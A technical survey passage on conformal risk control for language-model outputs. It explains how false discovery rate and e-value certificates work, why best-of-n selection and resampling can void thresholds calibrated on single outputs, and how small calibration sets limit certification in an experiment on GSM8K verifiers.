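The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system accepts any outputs, since accepting none gives an FDR of zero. Gui and colleagues therefore measure power, the expected share of acceptable outputs that the system accepts. With a large batch and a large calibration set, the threshold approaches the lowest score above which the selective error is at most alpha. Power then depends on how well the reward score separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs.

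### Question answering and X-ray reports

The question-answering experiments used OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, with batches of 500 questions from TriviaQA or CoQA. An answer counted as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3. Gui and colleagues started from 100, 500 or 2,000 labelled questions and used 70% of them to tune and train the predictor, which left 30, 150 or 600 for calibration.

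Averaged over 500 repetitions, FDR stayed at or below the target throughout. Power depended heavily on the language model. On TriviaQA with alpha at 0.05, the system accepted up to 50% of LLaMA-2's acceptable answers but almost none of OPT's. FDR never exceeded 25% for LLaMA-2 or 50% for OPT, however high the target. These ceilings are roughly the models' own error rates, since the system accepts everything once the target is high enough. At 50% power and an alpha of 0.05, the system would therefore accept about 190 acceptable LLaMA-2 answers and at most about 10 unacceptable ones from a batch of 500 (own arithmetic).

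More labels raised power slightly, mostly at small alpha. One reason is that the smallest possible p-value with m calibration outputs is 1/(m + 1). By my arithmetic, with 30 calibration outputs and alpha at 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg must accept at least 323 of the 500 answers or none. The minimum falls to 67 with 150 calibration outputs and to 17 with 600. Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled examples are enough. They suggest using 30% to 50% of them to train the predictor and another 20% to tune its features.

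They compared this with a simple baseline that prompts the model for the probability that its answer is true and accepts the answer if this is at least 1 − alpha. The baseline exceeded the target FDR and had lower power. On its own, self-evaluation was one of the least useful features for OPT. The best features measured how many words the 20 sampled answers had in common.

Some of the recorded errors come from incorrect labels. LLaMA-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub" to a question about the club in the film *Cabaret*. The reference answer was "KitKat", which shares no whole word with "Kit Kat Klub", so the answer was labeled unacceptable. The system accepted it because its reward score of 0.505 was above the threshold of 0.388, so a correct answer counted as a false discovery.

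For chest X-rays, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model that combines an image encoder with GPT-2. They counted a report as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched those of the radiologist's report. FDR again stayed at or below the target, and 150 calibration reports gave useful power, although less than in question answering. In one example, the model described a greatly enlarged heart where the radiologist had found a normal one. The system withheld this report because its reward score, 0.194, was below the threshold of 0.592.

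A report that misses one serious finding, such as a collapsed lung, can still count as acceptable under the lenient X-ray label because it matches on 12 or 13 labels (own inference). Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human judges can disagree, and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

### Losses that differ in size

A pass/fail label treats a report with one small slip the same as one that is wrong throughout. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, replace the label with a loss L between 0 and 1. They define the marginal deployment risk (MDR) as

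MDR = E[L × ψ],

where ψ is 1 if the system accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't. A rejected output contributes nothing. If L is 1 for unacceptable outputs and 0 for acceptable ones, MDR is the joint error. Over a batch, an MDR of at most alpha limits the expected total loss to alpha times the batch size.

Their proof uses e-values. Here, an e-value is a non-negative number E, computed without knowing L, for which the expected value of L × E is at most 1. The system accepts the output if E ≥ 1/alpha. For an accepted output, alpha × E is at least 1, so L × ψ is never more than alpha × L × E, which has an expected value of at most alpha.

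Bai and Jin show that, with the recommended setting, this rule makes the same decisions as conformal risk control. Suppose that 9 of 99 calibration outputs score at least as well as the new one and contain errors, but their losses add up to only 3.2. Then (3.2 + 1)/100 = 0.042, so the system accepts the output at alpha = 0.05. With pass/fail labels, each of the 9 would count as a loss of 1, giving (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10, and the system would reject the output (own arithmetic).

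Like the joint error, MDR can be low even if the few accepted outputs are risky, so Bai and Jin add a second criterion, selective deployment risk (SDR). SDR is the expected loss per accepted output in a batch, and it equals FDR for pass/fail losses. The procedure computes an e-value for each output and accepts the k outputs with the largest e-values, using the largest k for which all k e-values are at least (batch size)/(alpha × k).

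Bai and Jin also derive the score that maximizes the total value of accepted outputs. Each accepted output has a value r(x), such as the time it saves, and l(x) is the expected loss on prompt x. As the calibration set grows, the best score under an MDR limit ranks prompts by l(x)/r(x), lowest first, because this order gives the most value per unit of expected loss. Under an SDR limit, the best score ranks them by (l(x) − alpha)/r(x), because only expected loss above alpha counts against the limit.

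The two rankings can disagree. Suppose alpha is 0.1, output A has an expected loss of 0.30 and a value of 1, and output B has an expected loss of 0.12 and a value of 0.3. The MDR ratios are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, which puts A first. The SDR ratios are 0.20 for A and 0.07 for B, which puts B first (own arithmetic). If every output has the same value, both criteria rank by expected loss alone, so a reward model that orders prompts correctly by expected loss is already optimal.

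Bai and Jin tested the method on radiology reports, using 200 for training, only 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. The loss was a weighted sum of missed and invented findings. Over 100 runs, average MDR and SDR stayed within their targets. Scores that accounted for value helped in simulations but made little difference here or in the tests on drug candidates and hospital stays, probably because dividing by value hardly changed the ranking. In simulations, thresholds based on general concentration inequalities accepted far fewer outputs, but they are designed for a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration draws.

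### Choosing the tolerance after seeing the scores

All of these procedures require the user to fix alpha in advance. But a user who set alpha at 10% and then sees a p-value of 0.01 will be tempted to claim an error rate of 1%. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, show why p-values don't allow this and replace them with a score that does.

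A p-value limits the error probability separately for each fixed alpha. Suppose a user claims an error tolerance of 1% when the p-value is at most 0.01, and 5% when it is between 0.01 and 0.05. The probability that an output is unacceptable and has a p-value in the first range can be 1%, and for the second range it can be 4%. Dividing each probability by the claimed tolerance and adding the results gives 0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8. With either tolerance used throughout, the ratio would be at most 1 (own arithmetic).

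Dhillon and colleagues call the expected value of this ratio "size distortion". On each prompt, the ratio is 1/alpha if the user accepts an incorrect response and 0 otherwise. They guarantee that its expected value is at most 1, no matter how the user picks alpha after seeing the scores. For a fixed alpha, this is the usual guarantee that the probability of accepting an incorrect response is at most alpha.

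Let v be a non-negative number that a frozen model gives to a response, higher if the response looks correct. For each calibration prompt, take the highest v among its incorrect responses, or 0 if there are none, and let S be the sum of these values. The e-score is

e-score = (v + S) / ((m + 1) × v),

and the user accepts responses whose e-score is at most alpha. The most damaging choice of alpha is the lowest e-score of any incorrect response to the new prompt. The ratio is then (m + 1) × v/(v + S). Here v/(v + S) is the new prompt's share of a total over all m + 1 prompts, and by exchangeability that share averages at most 1/(m + 1). The ratio therefore averages at most 1.

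P-values depend only on the order of the scores, whereas e-scores also depend on their size. Suppose v is the estimated odds that a response is correct, there are 99 calibration prompts and S is 20. A response with an estimated 95% chance of being correct has odds of 19 and an e-score of 39/1,900, or about 2%. If one more calibration prompt had an incorrect response with an estimated 99.9% chance of being correct, S would rise by 999 and the e-score to about 54% (own arithmetic, with 100 prompts in the second case). A single overconfident mistake can therefore make the method reject nearly everything. Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from three versions of v to make the result less dependent on any one of them.

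The experiments used existing reward models. For mathematics, two process reward models, which score each step of a solution, were applied to one generated solution per prompt and its partial versions. For general instructions and questions about common misconceptions, a reward model called UltraRM scored single responses, and GPT-4's ratings were used as labels. Half of the data was used for calibration. With the worst-case alpha, the average size distortion over 100 random splits was as follows.

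| Task | P-values | Combined e-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.21 | 0.94 |
| Instruction-following and helpfulness | 9.60 | 0.94 |
| Truthfulness and honesty | 7.55 | 1.01 |

Chance could produce the 1.01 over 100 splits. E-scores were more conservative, and with tolerances capped at 1 they accepted a smaller share of the correct responses than p-values did. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* applies e-values to conformal selection to allow the FDR level to be chosen afterwards.

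Size distortion is still an average over every claim the user makes. Suppose a user claims a 1% error rate on a tenth of prompts and 10% on the rest, and the true rate is 5% in both groups. The size distortion is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. This satisfies the guarantee, even though the responses accepted at 1% are wrong five times as often as the user claims (own arithmetic).

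## Why taking the highest-scoring candidate invalidates a threshold set on single outputs

Conformal risk control and conformal alignment both calibrate on one output per prompt. If a developer applies the certified threshold to the highest-scoring output from best-of-n, the certificate does not cover that output, because it is not exchangeable with the single outputs used for calibration, and its joint error can be far above alpha.

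### How large the error can get

Take one prompt, and let a be the probability that a single candidate scores above the threshold and is unacceptable. Best-of-n can return an accepted but unacceptable output only if at least one of the n candidates fits this description. Each candidate avoids it with probability 1 − a. The candidates are independent draws, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − a)^n. The joint error of best-of-n on this prompt is therefore at most

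1 − (1 − a)^n.

In practice a differs between prompts, and a certificate limits only its average. The formula 1 − (1 − a)^n still gives an upper bound with the average in place of a. The formula is concave in a, since its slope, n(1 − a)^(n − 1), falls as a rises, so by Jensen's inequality its average is never more than its value at the average a. The same argument covers conformal risk control, which bounds a only on average over calibration sets. With Learn-then-Test, the bound holds with probability 1 − delta over calibration draws (own derivation).

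For a certified joint error of 5%, the bound grows quickly (own arithmetic).

| Candidates per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible joint error | 5.0% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 80.6% |

Best-of-n reaches the bound if all prompts have the same a and unacceptable outputs get the highest scores, so that a single one among the n candidates always wins. The error rate is lower if the errors fall on a few prompts. Suppose a is 0.5 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest, which again averages 5%. Best-of-32 then returns an accepted but unacceptable output on at most 10% of prompts, because the other 90% never produce one (own arithmetic).

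*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related lower bound. In its construction, best-of-n loses a fixed amount of quality whenever one particular bad response enters the sample. The expected loss is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and ε√n, where ε measures the reward model's error. Adding candidates therefore increases the expected loss in this case, up to a limit. Finding out how close real certificates come to their worst case requires measurement.

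### Calibrating at alpha/n

The bound 1 − (1 − a)^n is at most n × a. A developer who wants a joint error of at most alpha under best-of-n can therefore calibrate single outputs at alpha/n. This works even if the candidates for a prompt depend on each other, as long as each one taken alone follows the base policy's distribution (own derivation).

Correcting the threshold for selection among n candidates requires many labels. With m calibration outputs, k of them unacceptable and above the threshold, conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ alpha/n. For alpha = 0.05 and n = 32, the right-hand side is 1/640, so the developer needs at least 639 labelled outputs, and with that many the threshold must lie at or above the score of every unacceptable one. Tolerating one unacceptable output above the threshold takes another 640 labels. Solving 1 − (1 − a)^32 = 0.05 exactly instead of dividing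 by 32 lowers the minimum only to 624. For a guarantee that holds with 90% confidence over calibration draws, Learn-then-Test needs 1,473 labels with no unacceptable outputs above the threshold (own arithmetic).

A threshold this strict rejects most single outputs, but best-of-n has n chances to pass it. If 2% of outputs pass on every prompt, best-of-32 accepts an output on 48% of prompts (own arithmetic). The correction's weakness is that it always assumes the worst case, in which the top scores belong to unacceptable outputs. A developer can avoid this by labeling best-of-n winners instead of single outputs, but the threshold then depends on n. The correction also requires a known n and candidates from the base policy, so it gives no guarantee for a policy trained to score highly.

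### Resampling until an output passes

Some systems draw one output at a time and return the first that passes the threshold. On any one prompt, the number of attempts doesn't affect the selective error, because the first accepted output is a random draw from the accepted outputs.

Resampling does change which prompts supply the accepted outputs. Suppose there are two equally common types of prompt. On easy prompts the system accepts 80% of outputs, and 1% of those are unacceptable. On hard prompts it accepts 5%, and 60% of those are unacceptable. With single draws, hard prompts supply few of the accepted outputs, so the selective error is

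(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.05) = 4.5%.

If the system resamples until it accepts something, every prompt yields one accepted output. Half of these come from hard prompts, so the selective error is the average of 1% and 60%, or 30.5%. Limiting the number of attempts gives an error between the single-output value and 30.5% (own arithmetic).

| Attempts allowed | Share of accepted outputs from hard prompts | Selective error | Joint error |
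|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| 32 | 44.6% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 30.5% | 30.5% |

A certificate for a selective error of 5% would be correct for single draws, but after unlimited resampling the actual error would be six times as high, even though the verifier's performance on each prompt is unchanged. The error was low for single draws because the system abstained on hard prompts, and resampling removes those abstentions.

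Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in code generation. They had at least 200 programs from each model for every task in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks with a few unit tests each. They accepted a program if it passed those tests and counted it as correct if it also passed the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+, an extension of HumanEval. The share of false positives, programs that passed only the original tests, rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues note that this is surprising at first, because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. They attribute it to strongly bimodal task difficulty: the models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the tasks that remain.

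The paper models this with two task types and values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. The probability that an accepted program is wrong is 16.5% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. With no limit on attempts, 28% of all accepted programs are wrong (own arithmetic, from the paper's model).

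Another attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that an accepted program is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the benefit of a correct program. From these figures, the odds are about 5.1 on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a working program does good, the system should make only one attempt (own arithmetic). In the experiments at this ratio, five attempts or fewer were optimal for all four models tested, even when computation was treated as free. For the Code Llama models, the share of false positives rose much more gradually, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

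No number of retries lets a weak model match a strong model's single-try accuracy if the weak model's programs are correct less often than that even after passing the tests. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would narrow it. The models are now old, but the shift towards hard prompts requires only that acceptance rates and error rates vary together.

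With few attempts and a strict verifier, the problem is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws n candidates and returns a random one among those accepted. Its success rate is lower by at most n times the verifier's average false positive rate (the probability of accepting a wrong candidate) than it would be with a verifier that misses as many correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one. With 32 candidates, the loss is at most 3.2 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 5%, the limit is 160 points, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100 (own arithmetic).

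### Coverage for the selected case

Statisticians met the same problem when using conformal prediction to screen drug candidates. Even if prediction sets contain the true value in 90% of all cases, a chemist looks only at the few candidates that seem most promising, and the 10% of misses may be concentrated among them. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a general theory of this problem.

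Suppose ten compounds are equally potent and a model predicts each one's potency with an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. An interval of 0.9 on either side of the prediction has 90% coverage. The compound with the highest prediction has the largest error, and its interval misses if that error is above 0.9. Any one compound has such an error with probability 5%, so the top compound's interval misses with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40% (own arithmetic). This equals the best-of-n bound with a = 0.05, because the predictions differ only in their errors.

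As with joint and selective error, if a rule picks a share s of cases, the miss rate among them can be as high as alpha/s. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset on which ordinary prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, were wrong.

Their target is selection-conditional coverage: given that the rule selected a case, its prediction set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − alpha. The difficulty is that selection breaks exchangeability between that case and the full calibration set. The remedy is to find the calibration cases that remain comparable to it:

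1. Swap the selected case with one calibration case, so that the calibration case takes its place in the test batch.
2. Run the selection rule again on the swapped data. If it selects the calibration case, add that case to a reference set.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case, then compute the usual conformal threshold from the reference set alone.

If the rule uses labels, the procedure has to consider each possible label for the selected case. The guarantee requires that the order of the calibration cases does not affect the rule, and that the selected case is exchangeable with the calibration cases given the rest of the test batch. The proof uses the usual rank argument. The selected case and each case in the reference set were equally likely to be the one selected, so the selected case's conformal score is equally likely to have any rank among them.

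For a rule that takes the K highest-scoring cases in a batch, the reference set is all calibration cases that score above the best case the rule left out. Suppose a system generates one output for each of 200 prompts and releases the ten with the highest reward scores. Of 1,000 calibration outputs, only about 55 score above the eleventh-best output in the batch and enter the reference set (own arithmetic). Selection-conditional coverage therefore needs many labels, much as a direct bound on selective error does.

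Best-of-n on a single prompt doesn't fully fit this rule, because its candidates all answer the same prompt while the calibration outputs answer others. If 31 of 32 candidates have very low scores, the prompt is probably hard, and the remaining candidate is not exchangeable with calibration outputs from a mixture of easy and hard prompts. The condition on the rest of the batch therefore fails unless the developer treats a prompt with all its candidates as one case (own derivation).

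A system can also make a second selection, based on the prediction set. With yes-or-no labels, the set may contain "acceptable", "unacceptable" or both. Releasing only outputs whose set contains "acceptable" alone is a further selection and needs another correction. Jin and Ren provide one for this kind of rule. They tested it on hospital records by predicting the length of stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. Among patients whose predicted range spanned at most five days, ordinary intervals missed the true length of stay too often. The corrected intervals were longer and had coverage close to the target.

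Selection can raise or lower the error rate of ordinary prediction sets, depending on where in the ranking the errors lie. In a screen of about 41,000 compounds for activity against HIV, Jin and Ren compared ordinary sets for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked compounds. With one conformal score, the sets covered the highest-ranked compounds more often than guaranteed and the lowest-ranked ones less often. With another score, the pattern reversed.

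### Reading best-of-n from score quantiles

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this dependence exact for best-of-n. They replace each reward score with its quantile u among the outputs for the same prompt, so that u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the probability that an output at quantile u is acceptable. The probability that best-of-n returns an acceptable output is then

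V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The formula, credited to earlier work, has a short proof. A candidate at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all fall below u, which happens with probability u^(n − 1), and any of the n candidates can be the winner. Averaging Q over prompts extends the result to a population of prompts. V(n) depends only on how the reward scores rank the candidates, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect it. At n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, which has almost no influence on a reward model's average accuracy.

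With a threshold at quantile t, the joint error of best-of-n is the integral of (1 − Q(u)) × n × u^(n − 1) from t to 1. If the threshold accepts the top 20% of outputs on every prompt and a quarter of those are unacceptable, the joint error for single draws is 5% regardless of where the unacceptable outputs fall within the accepted range, but the joint error for best-of-n depends on where they fall (own derivation and arithmetic).

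| Position of the unacceptable outputs among those accepted | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 5% | 18.5% | 80.6% |
| Spread evenly | 5% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| Lowest scores | 5% | 11.2% | 0.5% |

The first row is the worst case from the bound. In the last row, best-of-32 cuts the joint error to a tenth of the certified level, because an acceptable output nearly always outscores the unacceptable ones. Even in that row, the joint error rises at n = 4, because the system accepts an output on 59% of prompts instead of 20%. The selective error falls from 25% to 19% to 0.5%. These three rows look the same in a calibration set of single outputs that records only the joint error at the threshold.

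Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if Q never falls as u rises, V(n) never falls as n grows, so adding candidates never makes the returned output less likely to be acceptable. The joint error of best-of-n therefore cannot exceed the base policy's overall rate of unacceptable outputs. If that rate is 30%, the joint error under best-of-32 can still exceed a certified 5%, but it cannot reach 80.6% (own derivation). Even if Q falls somewhere, V(n) cannot have more peaks and dips than Q.

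### How the reward model's errors shape the top scores

Whether Q falls near the highest scores depends on how the reward model errs. Gui, Shao and colleagues study scores that equal true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit. A very high score can then mean that the output is good or that the error is large. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer large errors are than small ones.

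In a simple case, acceptable outputs have quality 1, unacceptable outputs have quality 0, and both are equally common. An unacceptable output then needs an error one unit larger than an acceptable output does to reach the same score. The table gives my own calculations of the probability that an output with a given score is acceptable, for three error distributions. Each has unit scale, and Student's t has three degrees of freedom.

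| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 73.1% | 53.4% |

With Gaussian errors, the probability of an error falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of size, so a higher score is always better evidence of quality, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, the probability falls by the same factor with each unit, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information, and best-of-n levels off. Student's t errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are comparatively common. At a score of 30, an error of 30 is almost as likely as one of 29, so the score is weak evidence of quality, and best-of-n eventually does no better than a random draw.

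The independence assumption matters because even Gaussian errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection if they vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. The highest scores then go to the outputs with the most variable errors. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

Simulations with up to n = 512 candidates agreed with the theory for Gaussian and Laplace errors. For heavy-tailed errors, quality fell within that range only if the tails were heavy enough. Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom are so close to Gaussian that quality was still rising at n = 512, although theory predicts an eventual fall. A test at one value of n therefore can't show that a larger n is safe. Gui, Shao and colleagues also bound what such a test can miss. If two reward models differ only in the top share d of scores, their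 best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^n. A defect confined to the top 0.1% can change accuracy by at most about 3.2 percentage points at n = 32, but by up to about 63 points at n = 1,000 (own arithmetic).

### Tests on 65 task and reward-model pairs

Gui, Shao and colleagues tested how often real reward models fail among their highest-scoring responses. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extended tests. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 with the average accuracy for the same prompts.

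In 59 pairs the top-scoring responses were at least as accurate as the average, and the six exceptions were all on MBPP+. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B improved on random choice at n = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. For three others, any selection reduced accuracy, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a single random response. The largest of these models, Nemotron-340B, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the loss.

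These results are good evidence that selecting by reward score usually lowers the overall error rate. They are weaker evidence about certificates, because top responses that beat the average can still be wrong far more often than a 5% target allows, and 32 responses provide no evidence about defects in the top 0.1% of scores. Failures also depend on details of the set-up. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, accuracy showed no clear decline when the reward model Tulu-3 8B received both question and answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. Blanking out the question while keeping the usual chat format did not reproduce the decline, so the changed format may have been partly responsible.

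A developer can cap n where the top scores are unreliable. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose a cap for each flagged pair on half of the data and tested it on the other half. This raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 9.2 points in the six exceptional pairs and 0.85 points across all 65. Examining the top of the ranking was only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting which pairs would benefit, and the difference was within the margin of error, so poor overall ranking accuracy already suggests that a cap may help.

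Pessimistic selection, another remedy, lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model may have scored wrongly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical outputs of the base policy. The network predicts these features badly on unusual outputs, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score before picking the highest-scoring candidate. On GSM8K, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 512 candidates, accuracy rose from 71.5% with the reward model alone to 81.1% with the penalty. The penalty protected less well on unfamiliar tasks. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy with the penalty still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% at 512 candidates, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone. Huang and colleagues instead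 apply pessimism to the whole distribution, by keeping the selected outputs close to what the base policy normally produces. Yu and colleagues argue that this can be too conservative, because it penalises unusual outputs whether or not the reward model scores them wrongly. Neither approach provides a certificate, and a threshold calibrated on the original scores of single outputs does not carry over, because the penalty changes both the scores and which outputs are selected.

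## An experiment: certified verifiers under best-of-32 selection

The worst-case calculations for best-of-n don't show how much errors rise with real verifiers. Balaji (2026) measured this for certificates on selective error in *Certified by Abstention*, a single-author preprint. With at most a few hundred labels, the procedure often issues no certificate. Much of the preprint deals with this problem, which also affects its selection results. Balaji discloses that a language model helped with the code, text and proofs, though the proofs are short enough to check by hand.

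### Seven models and five verifiers

Seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems by writing out their reasoning. Each written solution is a trace, and a trace is acceptable if its final answer matches the reference. The models' accuracy ranged from 33% to 91%. The study uses about 37,000 graded traces in total.

Balaji compared five verifiers. Each is a logistic regression that turns measurements of a trace into a reward score:

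- Confidence uses five statistics of the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens.
- The logit lens decodes the model's internal activations into words at each reasoning step and measures how these words change.
- The J-lens takes the same measurements with a different decoding method.
- The surface verifier measures how the meaning of the written steps shifts, using sentence embeddings.
- The probe works directly on activations from the middle of the model, so its inputs have no meaning that a person can read off.

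Balaji split each model's 167 to 395 problems into 30% for fitting the verifiers, 40% for calibration (67 to 158 problems) and 30% for testing. GSM8K is graded automatically, but the small number of problems simulates tasks where an expert must grade every answer. Each run used only one trace per problem because traces for the same problem depend on each other. Balaji did 1,000 runs for each pair of model and verifier. The main results cover 21 pairs, in which the verifier is confidence, the J-lens or the probe.

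The targets depend on a model's base error, the share of its traces that are wrong without any filter. If alpha equals the base error, accepting every trace meets the target, so Balaji also set alpha at 75% and 50% of the base error. Delta was 0.10 throughout.

The certification rule has four steps:

1. Sort the calibration traces by reward score, highest first.
2. Take up to 20 positions in this ranking, fixed in advance.
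3. For each position, count the wrong traces ranked above it and compute an exact binomial upper limit on their error rate, at level delta/20.
4. Among the positions whose limit is at most alpha, choose the one furthest down the ranking and use its score as the threshold. If no position passes, abstain.

The approach goes back to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which uses binary search to find the threshold and divides delta by the number of steps. The binomial test remains valid even though Balaji's thresholds are calibration scores rather than values fixed in advance. Given the score at a chosen position, the traces above it are independent draws from the outputs that this threshold accepts. The count must exclude the trace at that position because its score defines the threshold.

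### The certification floor

Suppose that m calibration traces score above a threshold and none of them is wrong. If the true selective error were alpha, the probability of this would be (1 − alpha)^m. With G thresholds to test, the rule certifies only if this probability is at most delta/G, which gives

m ≥ log(G/delta) / (−log(1 − alpha)).

For alpha = delta = 0.10 and G = 20, the right-hand side is 50.3, so the rule needs at least 51 accepted traces without an error. Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. At alpha = 0.05 the floor is 104, which is larger than the calibration set for four of the seven models. The rule accepted almost nothing at that target with any verifier.

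The floor is demanding for an accurate model such as Qwen3-8B. Its base error was about 9%, so about seven of its 74 calibration traces were wrong. With alpha equal to the base error, the floor is 58, and the 58 highest-scoring traces would all have to be correct for the rule to issue a certificate. A verifier that scored traces at random would achieve this about once in 160,000 calibration draws (own arithmetic). Confidence and the probe ranked traces somewhat better than chance here, and the J-lens ranked them slightly worse than chance. The rule issued a certificate in about 5% of runs or fewer with each of the three.

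A certificate is still unlikely at the floor of 51 accepted traces, where it requires zero errors. If the true selective error is 5% and the target is 10%, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.95^51, or 7% (own arithmetic). *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels a developer should plan for. For a fixed threshold, it finds the largest number of errors that still passes the test, then computes the probability of seeing no more than that many at the true error rate. With delta at 0.05 and the same error rates, an 80% chance of a certificate requires 179 accepted outputs. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 tools an agent can call, raises this to 450 per group. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407. The number of outputs required therefore depends far more on the gap between the true error and the target than on the number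 of groups.

The share of outputs a system can accept is also limited in a way that more labels cannot fix. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this limit by splitting a model's errors into accepted and rejected ones. If the system accepts a share p of outputs with an error rate of at most alpha among them, the accepted errors make up at most alpha × p of all outputs and the rejected errors at most 1 − p. The base error cannot exceed the sum of the two, so p is at most (1 − base error)/(1 − alpha). For Balaji's weakest model, with a base error of 68% and a target of 48%, even a perfect verifier could accept only 62% of traces (own arithmetic). The actual rule accepted 6% on average with the best verifier, so this limit explains little of why it accepted so few.

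### The lattice condition

Balaji also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that conformal alignment uses. The p-values here compare each new trace only with the wrong calibration traces. If there are w of these, a p-value is always a multiple of 1/(w + 1). When the procedure accepts R traces, the largest accepted p-value is at most alpha × R/(batch size). Since no p-value is below 1/(w + 1), R must be at least

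(batch size) / (alpha × (w + 1)).

With w = 25 wrong calibration traces and alpha = 0.10, the procedure accepts either at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing. Under the full lattice condition, it accepts something exactly when, for some positive whole number k, the share of the batch with p-values of at most k/(w + 1) is at least k/(alpha × (w + 1)). *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) had already studied how large the comparison sample must be relative to the number of tests.

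The condition is harder to meet for a more accurate model because the model produces fewer wrong traces and requires a stricter target. Six of the seven models had only about 6 to 24 wrong calibration traces. With alpha equal to the base error, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of runs on average. For Qwen3-8B, the minimum was larger than the batch, so the procedure could never accept anything.

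Much of this failure comes from the choice of p-value. Balaji's version holds the FDR to alpha times the base error (own derivation). When both are 10%, that limit is 1%, which is much stricter than the stated target. With conformal alignment's smaller p-values, the minimum for Qwen3-8B would fall to about 14% of the batch. The result therefore isn't evidence that conformal alignment would fail with these calibration sets.

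### How often an issued certificate is wrong

The guarantee limits the probability, over calibration draws, that the certified threshold has a true selective error above alpha. A procedure that abstains accepts nothing, so an abstention counts as an error of zero. A failure can therefore occur only in a draw that produces a certificate, and

P(wrong, given issued) = P(wrong) / P(issued) ≤ delta / P(issued).

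If delta is 0.10 and half of all draws produce a certificate, up to 20% of the certificates may be wrong. If 10% of draws or fewer produce one, every certificate may be wrong. A procedure that ignores the data can reach this limit by accepting everything in 10% of draws and abstaining in the rest. When the base error is above alpha, every certificate it issues is wrong, but the guarantee still holds because the procedure fails in only 10% of draws. Balaji calls this "validity by abstention".

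Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, find the same kind of penalty for a different target, the selective error averaged over calibration draws. Their method first certifies a safe starting threshold, a step that can fail with probability delta. When the average includes these failures, the bound on the selective error is alpha + (1 − alpha) × delta/(acceptance rate). With alpha at 0.10 and delta at 0.05, the bound is 32.5% at an acceptance rate of 20%, and 100% at an acceptance rate of 5% (own arithmetic). They show that abstaining after a failure does not remove the extra term.

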